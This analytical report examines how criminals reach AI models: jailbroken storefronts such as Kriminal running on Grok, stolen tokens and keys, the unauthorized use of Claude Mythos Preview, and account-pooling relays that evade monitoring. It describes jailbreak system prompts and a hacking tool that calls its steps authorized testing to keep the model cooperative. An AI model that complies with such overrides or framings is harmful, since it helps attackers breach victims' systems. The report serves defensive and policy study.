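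Some buyers do receive a working product. SOCRadar, a threat intelligence firm, paid for a product sold under the WormGPT name and had access within an hour, but found it "mediocre at best". Sales figures are scarcer than advertisements, and those that exist are small. In 2025, Scientific American counted at least 13 subscriptions sold by Xanthorox's developer. At the monthly price, 13 subscriptions would bring in no more than $3,900 a month. More than 600 people followed the developer's Telegram channel, so most people who follow these products seem not to buy them.

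Criminals with some skill have less reason to buy criminal AI products. Rapid7 says that free tools and stolen access to legitimate services are often the default at the cheap end of the market. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), a threat analyst says that hackers on forums regularly trade jailbreaks and discuss which models are best. They can use these jailbreaks without paying a middleman.

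The most damaging cases involve the abuse of ordinary AI accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money to keep it private, who worked directly with Claude. One used a victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another breached a software supplier and used that access to extract data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Nothing sold as WormGPT has a comparable record, so the abuse of ordinary accounts is better evidence of what AI does for serious criminals than products marketed as criminal AI.

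### Inside Kriminal

Kriminal shows how such a business works in 2026. ThreatDown, the business security arm of Malwarebytes, analyzed the product in August in *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*. Kriminal's site is on the open web, is indexed by Google, and looks like any software start-up's, with a status page and a checkout. It takes cryptocurrency and does no KYC checks. Its operators advertised Kriminal on a criminal network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API".

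There is a limited free plan, and the paid plans run from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800, or roughly six cents a message. Customers can also buy single messages for ten cents. Extras include dossiers compiled from public information, at 55 to 90 cents each, and cryptocurrency payment tracing, at 12 cents. The most expensive plan adds four "agents" for jobs such as writing exploits, following money and creating false identities.

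The site reported more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. If those figures are true, the average user had sent about eight messages, and all the messages would have earned $1,840 at ten cents each. The operators may have only just started counting. But they chose to advertise these figures, which don't suggest a large criminal operation.

ThreatDown's best evidence came from the code that Kriminal's site sends to every visitor's browser. The operators had left a list of their suppliers in the code, with a link to each supplier's billing page. xAI is listed as the main source of answers, along with several Grok 3 models. The list also includes Tavily, which provides web searches, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many companies' models. Kriminal used OpenRouter for Mistral Large and Llama 3.3.

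The chatbot's answers are weaker evidence, as ThreatDown acknowledges. When asked to drop its persona and name its model, it said it was Grok 4. The model listed in the code is from the same company but is a different version. Either the operators had upgraded without updating the list, or the chatbot was wrong. It also named Tavily as its search provider, which matches the code, and printed a system prompt that overrides the safety rules of whatever model receives it.

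Kriminal also charges 15 cents a message for a long-document model that ThreatDown identifies as Anthropic's Claude. The code doesn't show how Kriminal gets access to Claude. The operators might have an account with Anthropic, buy from a reseller, use a stolen key, or sell something else under Claude's name. The code is strong evidence that they set up their service to rent Grok, but much weaker evidence that their customers ever reached Claude. Only the suppliers' records could establish which model answered a particular request.

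ThreatDown argues that the service is hard to shut down because each supplier sees only a part of it. Cloudflare, which carries the site's traffic, can't tell what the traffic is for, and NowPayments, which handles the cryptocurrency, can't tell what a payment bought. The other entries here follow from what each company does for Kriminal:

| Supplier | What it provides | What it could see |
|---|---|---|
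| xAI | Grok, the main model | The text of requests, including Kriminal's added instructions, and the account that pays |
| OpenRouter | A route to Mistral Large and Llama 3.3 | The requests it passes on, and the account that pays |
| Tavily | Web searches | The search terms |
| Google Cloud | Hosting | The hosting account and the running site |
| Cloudflare | Delivery of web traffic | The traffic, but not its purpose |
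| NowPayments | Cryptocurrency checkout | The payments, but not what they bought |

However, some suppliers could detect the misuse more easily than others. Kriminal attaches the same block of instructions to every request, so xAI would repeatedly receive the same jailbreak from one customer. It could not see who typed each request, because Kriminal stands in between, but it could close Kriminal's account without knowing that. Shutting down the whole site might take a dozen complaints to a dozen companies, as ThreatDown says, but xAI could cut off its main model alone if it looked for the repeated jailbreak.

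SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026) notes that Grok's rules forbid both jailbreaking and reselling its answers. When the article appeared on 19 August, it was not publicly known whether xAI had acted against the accounts behind Kriminal.

### A leak and a dependency

The simplest conclusion is that criminals can get around access controls. They were using GPT-3.5 in 2023, Gemini in 2025 and Grok in 2026, each time in breach of the provider's rules, and a customer could do the same for the price of a streaming subscription. Providers were often slow to react even when told about the misuse. Lin and colleagues reported the chatbots they had found to Poe and FlowGPT in late 2023, and most were still available in March 2024.

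But the models that reached criminals were on general sale, so defenders had hardly any head start with them. Kriminal's operators needed only a paying customer's account to rent Grok, and the refusals and filters meant to stop misuse either failed or did not stop enough of it. None of these products offered an outsider verified access to Claude Mythos Preview or one of OpenAI's cyber models. ThreatDown predicted in July 2026 that models as capable as Mythos would reach criminal markets within about six months, but the company sells protection against them. Anthropic detected no malicious cyber operations on its Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and nothing in the market for criminal chatbots suggests that defenders had lost their head start on restricted models by then.

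The same evidence shows that criminals lack a comparable model of their own, which gives providers some power over them. OpenAI put three services out of business in 2024 just by retiring old models. In February 2026, Google reported that it had disabled all the accounts and projects it had linked to Xanthorox. Ciancaglini and Sancho describe a similar weakness in malware that gets new code from a commercial model while it runs. Once the provider revokes the API key, that function stops working on every infected machine.

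The value of suppliers' power to cut off sellers depends on how often they use it and how quickly sellers recover. Xanthorox is a discouraging example. Rapid7 was able to publish Xanthorox's price list as late as June 2026, four months after Google announced the cut-off, and ThreatDown included Xanthorox among the storefronts it examined that month. The developer may have found another supplier, returned to Google under another name, or simply kept advertising. Closing an account disrupts a seller's business. That could be enough to end a business with a few dozen customers, but it is only a nuisance if the seller can open another account the same afternoon.

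Sellers can also spread their risk across several models. Ciancaglini and Sancho regard downloadable uncensored models as weaker than the Gemini model Xanthorox uses, which is why sellers rely on suppliers who might cut them off at any time. If downloadable models become good enough, sellers will no longer have that reason to rely on such suppliers. Kriminal's operators already listed Mistral Large and Llama 3.3, both open-weight models, so losing Grok might have given them a worse product without putting them out of business.

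## How do stolen accounts and keys get around identity checks?

The sellers of criminal chatbots built their products on models that anyone could buy. To use a restricted model, a criminal needs the account of someone the provider has approved, and one way to get one is to steal it.

Providers verify customers before approving an account and check credentials at log-in, but they don't repeat either check for every request. After log-in, the server sends the browser a session token, a string that the browser stores and attaches to each later request. A thief who copies the token into another browser can continue the victim's session. The thief then needs neither a password nor a second factor, as Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers* explains. Software uses an API key to authenticate its requests in the same way.

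Suppose a provider vets a hospital's security team, and a thief then copies a token from one of the team's computers. The provider was right to approve the team, but the thief's requests now look like the hospital's. A hardware passkey doesn't stop the thief, because the provider checks it only at login.

Researchers at the security firm Sysdig coined the term LLMjacking in May 2024 for attacks in which criminals use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. The term now also covers stolen AI accounts and hijacked servers. Morin (2026) describes in *LLMjacking* how scattered attacks had grown into a market by early 2026. The first attackers used whichever models the victim had already enabled. Some later tried to enable others, so a stolen account can be worth more to a thief than the owner's use of it would suggest.

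### From an infected computer to a buyer

Much of the trade starts with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, session tokens and keys from a computer. Infostealers were not designed specifically to steal AI accounts, and they usually arrive with unofficial downloads. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* gives the example of a computer in Israel whose owner had downloaded a doctored copy of the strategy game Hearts of Iron IV.

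The operators bundle the data from each machine into a "log". They sell subscriptions to new logs and give some away as samples. Buyers run software that picks out the AI accounts and checks which tokens still work. They then use the access or sell it on. According to Gizmodo's *There's a New Black Market Just for Stolen ChatGPT and Claude Logins*, sellers on Telegram offer bulk discounts, round-the-clock customer support and money-back guarantees. The guarantees suggest that stolen log-ins fail often enough to worry buyers.

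Criminals also find API keys that programmers have left in apps and configuration files. Anthropic describes a suspected affiliate of the ShinyHunters extortion group who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for secrets left inside. Sysdig points to servers that run AI applications. Companies often set these servers up in a hurry, and one server can hold keys for several AI providers along with database passwords.

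Okta, a company that sells log-in security, measured what one free sample contained. The sample appeared on Telegram on 2 August 2026 and held data from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. These are some of Okta's counts:

| Provider | Different tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (all services) | 9,829 | 9,213 | 4,144 |
| Microsoft (all services) | 2,491 | 1,763 | 1,753 |
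| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 404 |
| Cursor, a coding tool | 32 | 16 | 26 |
| Poe | 28 | 25 | 26 |

Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related tokens, but this is true only if every Google log-in counts as AI-related, including those of people who only read their email. The Anthropic figures are more informative. About 7% of the machines held an Anthropic token, and fewer than a third of those tokens had not expired. OpenAI is missing from the table because it encrypts its tokens, which Okta counted separately. Okta found 2,937 encrypted log-in tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can't read an encrypted token but may still be able to use it.

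Working API keys were much rarer. Okta found 24, for Google's Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or about one for every 245 machines.

An unexpired token may still be useless, since the user may have logged out or the provider cancelled the session. Free samples may also be worse than the logs that criminals pay for. More importantly, Okta's counts don't separate ordinary accounts from those of vetted security workers. Vetted workers make up a tiny share of AI users and are probably less likely than most to install a pirated game, so a sample like this one would seldom include them. But a thief who wants a particular security firm's access can attack that firm directly instead of waiting for its credentials to appear in stolen logs.

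Stolen accounts can supply a great deal of computing. Okta cites a software architect who received a bill for $25,000, a company that tests AI and lost $600,000 in credits through one stolen key, and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, reports that illicit sellers sometimes charge 70% to 90% less than the standard subscription price. Some sell stolen access, while others open accounts under false names and pool the free credits.

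### What the decoys caught

Some AI servers have no log-in. Companies and hobbyists who run open-weight models on their own machines often use Ollama, a free program that doesn't require a password by default. If the owner connects the server to the internet without adding one, anyone who finds it can use it.

In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe an attack campaign found by their employer, the security firm Pillar Security. The firm ran decoy servers that imitated unprotected AI systems and recorded everyone who tried to use them. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day.

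Cohen and Fogel traced part of this traffic to a business with three stages. Bots scanned the internet for open AI servers. Other machines then tested the servers, typically two to eight hours after a public scan, to check which models were available and the quality of their responses. Those machines shared infrastructure with a marketplace that sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% off, for cryptocurrency or PayPal. Its operator advertised on Discord and Telegram.

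Decoys are good evidence that people are hunting for open servers, because almost everyone who visits one is looking for something to exploit. It is hard to infer from them how much access criminals obtain, since a session may be a single question to check whether the server answers, and a decoy can't show how many real servers the same bots found. The total also includes attackers who had nothing to do with the marketplace. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign to find ways into companies' files and databases through the software that connects them to AI models.

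The decoys also don't show where the marketplace got its closed models. An open Ollama server normally runs open-weight models, so it can't supply Claude or GPT. Some of the other systems that Cohen and Fogel list, such as company chatbots without a log-in, may pass requests to a closed model, and the marketplace's operator may also have bought stolen keys elsewhere. These attackers were looking for systems without identity checks, and Cohen and Fogel expect that requiring a log-in would be enough to stop opportunists of this kind.

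### Attacks on someone else's account

Hijacked AI can be used for hacking as well as resale. On 12 June 2026, Sysdig's researchers watched someone use an open Ollama server to run an automated hacking tool. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes how the tool divided a break-in into steps and used the model to work out each one. The model identified the software on a target, matched it to known flaws and wrote an exploit. Once the tool was inside, the model picked out passwords from stolen files and chose the next command. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so the researchers could see how it was designed.

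In the first session, which lasted about eight and a half hours, the developer kept adding steps and rewriting old ones. The tool was used again two days later with the additions in place. Every target was on a private practice network, and Clark accepts that the developer's purpose may have been legitimate. The instructions at every step described the work as an authorized test. Clark thinks this wording was meant to keep the model cooperative, although an honest tester would have written much the same.

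Clark's title refers to "stolen AI compute", but the developer hadn't stolen a key or an account. The tool's settings named models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, none of which an Ollama server can run, so the developer had apparently redirected a tool written for paid models to a free substitute. The case is evidence that hijacked servers can make attack tools cheaper to develop, but not that anyone got past a provider's checks.

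Anthropic's records are better evidence that criminals use stolen accounts to attack real victims. The ShinyHunters affiliate used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain, probed an identity company and continued an attack on a nonprofit. The same key was also used for work on an online shop for stolen payment cards. A politically motivated hacker also used stolen keys to attack several victims.

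Kirk points out that stolen access also helps hide the attacker, because investigators who trace an attack to an AI account find the account's owner, who is another victim. A KYC check may make this worse, because it attaches a verified name to requests that somebody else made.

All the attacks in Anthropic's report used its ordinary models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which the attackers could have bought access to. Stealing accounts and keys gave them free computing and hid their identities, but it didn't give them any capability that Anthropic reserved for defenders.

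### Mythos Preview on the day of its announcement

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and limited access to members of Project Glasswing. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people from a private online forum had been using the model since the day it was announced. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so there is little doubt that the group had access.

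Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems.

Most of the remaining story comes from one unnamed person, quoted in the extract of Bloomberg's article that appears in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*. This person had done contract work evaluating Anthropic's models and had permission to use some of them. The group, which collects information about unreleased models on a private Discord channel, guessed Mythos Preview's location from the format Anthropic had used for earlier models. A data breach at Mercor, a start-up that helps AI companies train their models, had revealed details of that format.

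The person said the group wanted to play with new models and had used Mythos Preview for things like building simple websites, avoiding questions about security partly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The person also claimed the group had access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody else has confirmed this.

The description of the group as harmless calls for some caution because it came from the contractor whose access the group had used. Anthropic later found no malicious cyber activity on its Mythos models, which gives the description some support. But that finding depends on Anthropic's ability to spot misuse, and its April statement suggests it may have learned of the group from Bloomberg. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, notes that the group reportedly still had access when the story broke. Anthropic doesn't seem to have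 published a fuller account since.

A stricter identity check would probably not have prevented this, because the contractor was a real person with permission to evaluate Anthropic's models. If the person's account is accurate, that permission also gave access to a model the contractor was not supposed to use, and the contractor let other people in. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* calls the incident a vendor security failure as much as a failure in governing the model, which seems fair. Still, Anthropic chose to let models run in the vendor's environment.

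David Lindner, the security chief of the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. A rough calculation supports this. If 50 organisations each gave 50 employees access to the model, and each employee independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 92%. Lindner also asserted that China must already have breached the model, but the only evidence he offered was that a Discord group had done so.

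The incident was embarrassing because Anthropic's controls are supposed to put defenders first, but they had left CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, behind the group. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic's Mythos before CISA did* (2026) reports that CISA still did not have the model after the group had got it.

Even so, nobody has shown that criminals got usable access. A few hobbyists with a contractor's log-in are much less dangerous than a ransomware gang that can search for flaws for weeks. No similar break-in at a restricted cyber model seems to have become public since. Anthropic did report one case of illicit distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) involving its "Fable or Mythos-class models". That category includes Fable, which Anthropic sells to the public, so the case may not have involved a restricted model.

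### What limits a thief

Most defences against account theft try to shorten the thief's access or limit how much computing it provides.

The stronger security setting that OpenAI imposes on vetted individuals requires passkeys. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that it also turns off less secure options: passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and account recovery by email. A thief can still copy a token after the victim has logged in, but the setting shortens sessions, so a stolen token should stop working sooner. It also lets users see and end their open sessions.

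A provider can also end sessions itself. In 2026 Anthropic noticed that someone was taking Claude sessions from infostealer data and using up the victims' allowances. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Warns Claude Users of Infostealer Malware Infections* that the company signed the victims out, removed their saved payment cards and refunded charges it identified as unauthorized. That ended the thefts it had found but left the victims' computers infected. Anthropic warned by email that "your next login session could be stolen the same way", as quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*.

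How quickly a provider can cancel a token depends partly on the token's design. Some services look up each token in a central list, so deleting the entry ends the session. Others issue signed tokens that any server can check without a list, and these generally work until they expire. Okta found that most signed tokens in its sample lasted between a few minutes and an hour. But the browser uses a longer-lived refresh token to get new ones, and malware can steal that too.

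A more thorough remedy is Device-Bound Session Credentials, which cryptographically tie the token to one device so that a copy is useless on another computer. Chrome 145 for Windows, which Google released in March 2026, supports them, but each website must also add support, and Okta considers adoption to be at an early stage. Google's previous attempt, which encrypted sensitive data in the browser from 2024, delayed infostealer developers only briefly. Device-bound tokens should be harder to get around, although someone who controls the victim's computer could still use the account from there.

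Criminals also steal tokens from systems that the account's owner doesn't control. After one ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software supplier, the attackers took about 34 hours to copy more than 2,100 sets of Microsoft log-in tokens belonging to over 40 companies. They could have copied the tokens even if those companies had given every employee a hardware key.

Address limits reject requests from outside an approved network, even when the key is valid. They are probably the best protection for a company's API key, and OpenAI's default for GPT-6 Cyber takes a similar approach. An intruder already inside the company's network would get past them. They also suit offices better than independent researchers, who may work from home, at conferences or on clients' premises.

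Spending caps limit how much a thief can do before anyone notices. Carlini and colleagues paid roughly $20 a run to search OpenBSD with Mythos Preview. At that rate, a $200 cap would limit a thief to ten runs, as in the earlier example, and about a 1% chance of finding a serious flaw. On the same assumptions, the software architect's $25,000 would buy 1,250 runs and a 71% chance. The nearly $1 million that another victim lost would pay for 50 searches as large as the OpenBSD one. The bills that Okta cites are therefore large enough to matter, if criminals could run them up on a restricted model.

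The spending cap that best restrains a thief would also stop a defender from doing the work the model is for. Carlini and colleagues would have reached a $200 cap after 1% of their search. Theft is also harder to spot on a vetted account, because a security team asks for exploits every day. Sudden requests for exploits from a florist's account would give the provider good reason to suspect theft. With a security team, the provider has to rely on other signs, such as a new location or unusual hours.

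Refusals give some protection even after a theft. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber* explains that the safeguards for vetted users still block malware deployment, credential theft and attacks on other people's systems. A thief with one of these accounts would get help finding flaws but should meet refusals when trying to exploit them. The most permissive tiers would refuse much less.

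Nearly all of these defences depend on the account's owner wanting to keep strangers out. The contractor in the Mythos Preview case apparently did not. An owner willing to share access can log in with the passkey, approve the new device and raise the spending cap, and the provider will see a verified customer doing nothing unusual.

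## How does resale separate the user from the verified customer?

Some businesses, known as relays, pool accounts and resell access to models without the provider's permission. Customers send their requests to the relay, which forwards each one through an account it controls and returns the answer. The provider sees the relay's account, payment details and internet address, but not who wrote the request.

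*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examined five open-source gateways, the kind of software resellers use to run their services. Every gateway gave each customer a separate log-in, but by default none tied a customer to a particular provider account. Three of the five chose an account separately for each request. One person's work can therefore be spread across many accounts, each of which also carries parts of other people's work.

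Pooling barely weakens refusals and filters, because the model still reads each request and can decline it. It weakens monitoring much more, because monitoring depends on connecting one request with the next. Suppose half of a criminal's requests are for exploits, which would be conspicuous on a private account. If a relay combines all the criminal's requests with those of 49 honest programmers who each send as many, and spreads them evenly across its accounts, exploits make up 1% of each account's traffic. Bans also lose most of their effect, because the criminal can still use the rest of the pool after one account is closed. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a single network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed one customer's large-scale copying of Claude with unrelated requests.

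### Licensed, grey-market and criminal sellers

Some resale is allowed. Amazon and Google sell Claude through their cloud services with Anthropic's agreement, and aggregators such as OpenRouter resell models openly. The provider may still know little about who is using its model. Sun and colleagues found signs that OpenRouter also served different customers through shared credentials on some routes. But a licensed reseller is a known company with a contract, so the provider can ask it to identify a customer or cut one off.

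Grey-market relays mostly serve people who can't buy directly or want a discount. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, where people call relays "transfer stations". Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* lists professors, students, technology workers and hobbyists among their customers. They typically pay about one yuan for a dollar's worth of use, usually through Alipay or WeChat, though Chainalysis' *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency also helps the market run.

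*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) found even lower prices, with median discounts of 94% to 98% at the ten cheapest of the 49 relays it tracked. One package offered $3,333 of Claude use for 425 yuan. Lenhard converts this to 13 cents per dollar of use, but the price is 0.13 yuan, or about two cents.

Nobody knows how many relays there are. *80,000 relay servers help users in China...* (Markovic, 2026) gives the number as 80,000 in its headline and "over 10,800" in its summary. Some sellers operate openly enough to rent offices. In one ordinary Beijing building, six of the roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*.

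Criminal sellers offer stolen accounts and keys, or accounts opened with stolen payment cards. Okta's researchers judge in *free tokens for sale* that Chinese-language relays outnumber the English-language criminal services and run at a much larger scale. The two trades overlap. Qian notes that accounts bought with stolen cards can end up in a grey-market pool, but could not establish how many do.

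Most relay customers are therefore probably not criminals, although no one has counted them. This makes relays useful cover for criminals, who look like other customers avoiding a regional ban. A provider that closes a pooled account will mainly inconvenience programmers and students.

A relay hides its users from the AI provider, but the relay's operator can read everything that passes through. A criminal who finds a valuable flaw this way has also shown it to a stranger who may keep logs. Qian reports talk among Chinese developers that operators earn more from selling logs than from selling access, though nobody has verified it.

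One customer can also find out whether another has sent a particular text. Providers save computation by storing the processed opening of a long prompt, and they report how much of each new request they could reuse. Sun and colleagues sent a long text through a gateway as one test customer, then sent the same text as a second customer with a separate log-in. With OpenAI's models, the second customer's response showed 1,408 reused tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text), which revealed that somebody else had already sent the text. All five gateways leaked this information with both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models when customers shared an account.

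### What the buyer receives

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, tested whether unofficial services deliver the models they advertise. They searched the code published with papers at two AI conferences for programs that sent requests to unofficial services, then searched GitHub for other projects using the same services. They found 17 services, used in 187 academic papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the team finished writing.

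The team then closely audited three of the 17 services in late 2025. Qian's article incorrectly says they audited all 17. They tested eight models at each service, for 24 combinations. They sent questions chosen to tell models apart and compared the answers with those of known models, a method called fingerprinting. The method was right 96% of the time on test services whose models the researchers had chosen themselves.

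In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In three more, the model matched but its answers were unusually far from the official version's. These are some of the results:

| Model ordered | Closest match at service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
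| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat |

Service A appears to have sold GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, as GPT-5 at GPT-5's official price. But four of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, so not every mismatch looks like a swindle of that kind.

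A service can supply the right model and still give worse answers than the official API. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test at all three services, yet it answered only about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services had cut the model's thinking time to save money. Price did not predict how much accuracy a customer lost. Criminals would also have found the services less useful, because a jailbreak that worked very well on the official Gemini 2.5 Flash worked less well at all three, with scores for harmful answers falling from 0.90 to below 0.70.

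Zhang and colleagues tested only three services, and the models they tested are now old. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 services selling GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They call all of these services relays, though some may have the providers' permission. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the official version could answer and several cheaper models usually couldn't. They asked each question five times and compared the services' scores with the official API's.

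Seven of the ten services that undercut the official price gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the evidence for a link with price is only suggestive. Opus 5 got 41% of the answers right through the worst service, compared with 100% through the official API.

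When Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 combinations of relay and model had changed status. One relay that had matched the official Astra in the first round now sometimes gave answers that suggested an older model. A buyer who tests a relay therefore can't be sure it will still provide the same model two weeks later.

Bills were unreliable as well. Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one question, the official API reported 36 tokens and three of the services reported more than 4,400. The extra tokens may have come from hidden instructions that the services added, or the counts may have been false. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at only one of the five, and there the customer paid for the extra tokens.

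The two audits suggest that resale does leak access, but that buyers often get a degraded version of the advertised model or a different model altogether. This matters most for long tasks. If a relay sends one request in ten to a weaker model, an attack with 50 steps has about a 0.5% chance of running on the advertised model throughout. The weaker model may cope with many of the steps, but the attacker won't know which ones it handled. Four services also returned requests to use a tool when the researchers had switched tools off, which could confuse automated software, whether it belongs to an attacker or an honest programmer.

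But a patient criminal can shop around. Wu and colleagues never flagged nine of the 20 services, although their test would miss some substitution. It caught a simulated relay that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna only 4% of the time. They also left out services that accept only cryptocurrency or have no English interface. Criminals may well prefer some of those, and nobody has published a comparable test of them.

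### Free credits and invented customers

A relay needs a steady supply of accounts, and many come with free credit from providers. Okta describes a service called Poison Claude that charged 5% to 15% of the official price for Claude. Its operators explained on their website that they collected accounts with free cloud credit, such as the $100 that Amazon offered new customers, and spread requests across them. A page left open by mistake listed 881 users, 872 of them "active". Almost no online service has 99% of its users regularly using it, so "active" may only mean that the operators hadn't closed those accounts.

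A second service said its discounts came from start-up credits, which can reach $350,000 at Google. The sample response in its instructions had a label typical of Google's cloud, but Okta's researchers saw no such label when they tried the service, so it is unclear where its answers came from. This service also had fewer than 1,000 users.

Bots can open accounts in bulk. Okta logged more than 105,000 automated attempts to sign up for an AI video company's free trial from just 251 internet addresses. Its technical report gives the period as June 2023 to July 2026, or about 93 attempts a day. Kirk says the same number occurred in a single month, which would be about 3,500 a day. The addresses and email domains suggest that many of the people responsible were in China, but others were opportunists. One seller charged $40 for a ready-made account with the video company and falsely promised that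 it would become a paid membership when the trial ended. A criminal forum had already banned the seller for fraud.

### How far Google's evidence reaches

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers who pool accounts and automate registration so that they can use paid AI services anonymously and in bulk. It identifies two groups, both linked to China. One tried to use a publicly available program that opens premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The other, which has attacked governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a single service.

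This is good evidence that state-linked hackers want what relays offer and can build it themselves, but weaker evidence about criminals. Google mentions criminals only in general terms when it discusses obscured access, and gives no example of a criminal gang pooling accounts. It also describes a separate case in which criminals planned mass attacks using a previously unknown flaw, which it believes they found and exploited with an AI model's help. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini, and doesn't say which model it was or how the criminals got access, which may have been through an ordinary subscription.

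Criminals could use the same software, since much of it is free and public. But a gang that needs only one working account has little reason to run a pool. Pooling accounts is useful to someone who wants a lot of computing, expects many bans, or has customers to serve.

### Which remedies would work?

Providers could require licensed resellers to check their own customers and attach a stable identifier to each one's requests. The provider could then follow one customer's activity across accounts and ban that customer alone. Sun and colleagues propose a similar design to stop customers from learning about each other's prompts. In their model, passing each customer's identity to the provider's cache raised costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Giving every customer a separate compartment with the provider is harder, because Anthropic allows an organisation only 100 on its own API.

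An unlicensed relay would ignore such a duty or invent the identifiers. The duty could still hurt relays indirectly, because some of them get their accounts from licensed clouds. Feldman (2026) argues in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that the American government already has the tools to act against resellers. Those tools will probably work better against American suppliers of accounts and credit than against an operator in Beijing.

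A relay can get around stricter identity checks on account holders by paying somebody to pass them. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government ID and a live selfie. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries to complete such checks in person, and points to an earlier black market in which iris scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. Qian's account is based on desk research and informal conversations, and doesn't include a count of Claude accounts obtained this way. If the account is right, the provider holds the real name and face of someone who has never used the model.

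Network signals don't depend on honest answers at sign-up. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers look for the infrastructure typical of services that pool accounts. Anthropic used this kind of analysis to link about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies, and in one case to particular researchers, by comparing internet addresses, payment methods, timing and other request data. But those companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges in total, many built on the same few patterns. A criminal who sends a few hundred varied requests leaves much less data to compare. Bots can also sign up through ordinary household connections, which providers hesitate to block because honest customers use them too.

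Limiting trial credit makes relays less profitable. A relay that resells $100 of free credit at a tenth of its value takes in $10, so it can afford to spend several dollars on each account. If the credit were $10, the relay would take in $1, and many accounts would no longer be worth buying. Lower credit would also make the trial less useful to a student or a small security firm. And it would mainly drive out the cheapest relays, because people who can't buy Claude in their own country might pay a relay full price or more, as might a criminal who mainly wants to stay anonymous.

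Okta, which sells passkey technology, recommends requiring a passkey at sign-up and says it has not yet seen one used in any fake-registration campaign it tracks. That is encouraging, but fraudsters have no reason to use passkeys while so many services let them register without one. Okta also suggests replacing permanent API keys with short-lived credentials. These would limit how long a thief could use a stolen copy, but a relay that controls the account can keep renewing them.

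### Have restricted models reached the relays?

Anybody in a supported country could buy the models in these investigations. Poison Claude listed three versions of Opus and one of Sonnet, and Wu and colleagues chose services because they sold Astra or Opus 5. None of the investigations describes a relay selling Claude Mythos Preview or OpenAI's cyber models. But the investigators didn't set out to find one, and a seller with genuine access would have good reason not to advertise it widely. The lack of reports is therefore only weak evidence that restricted models haven't been resold this way.

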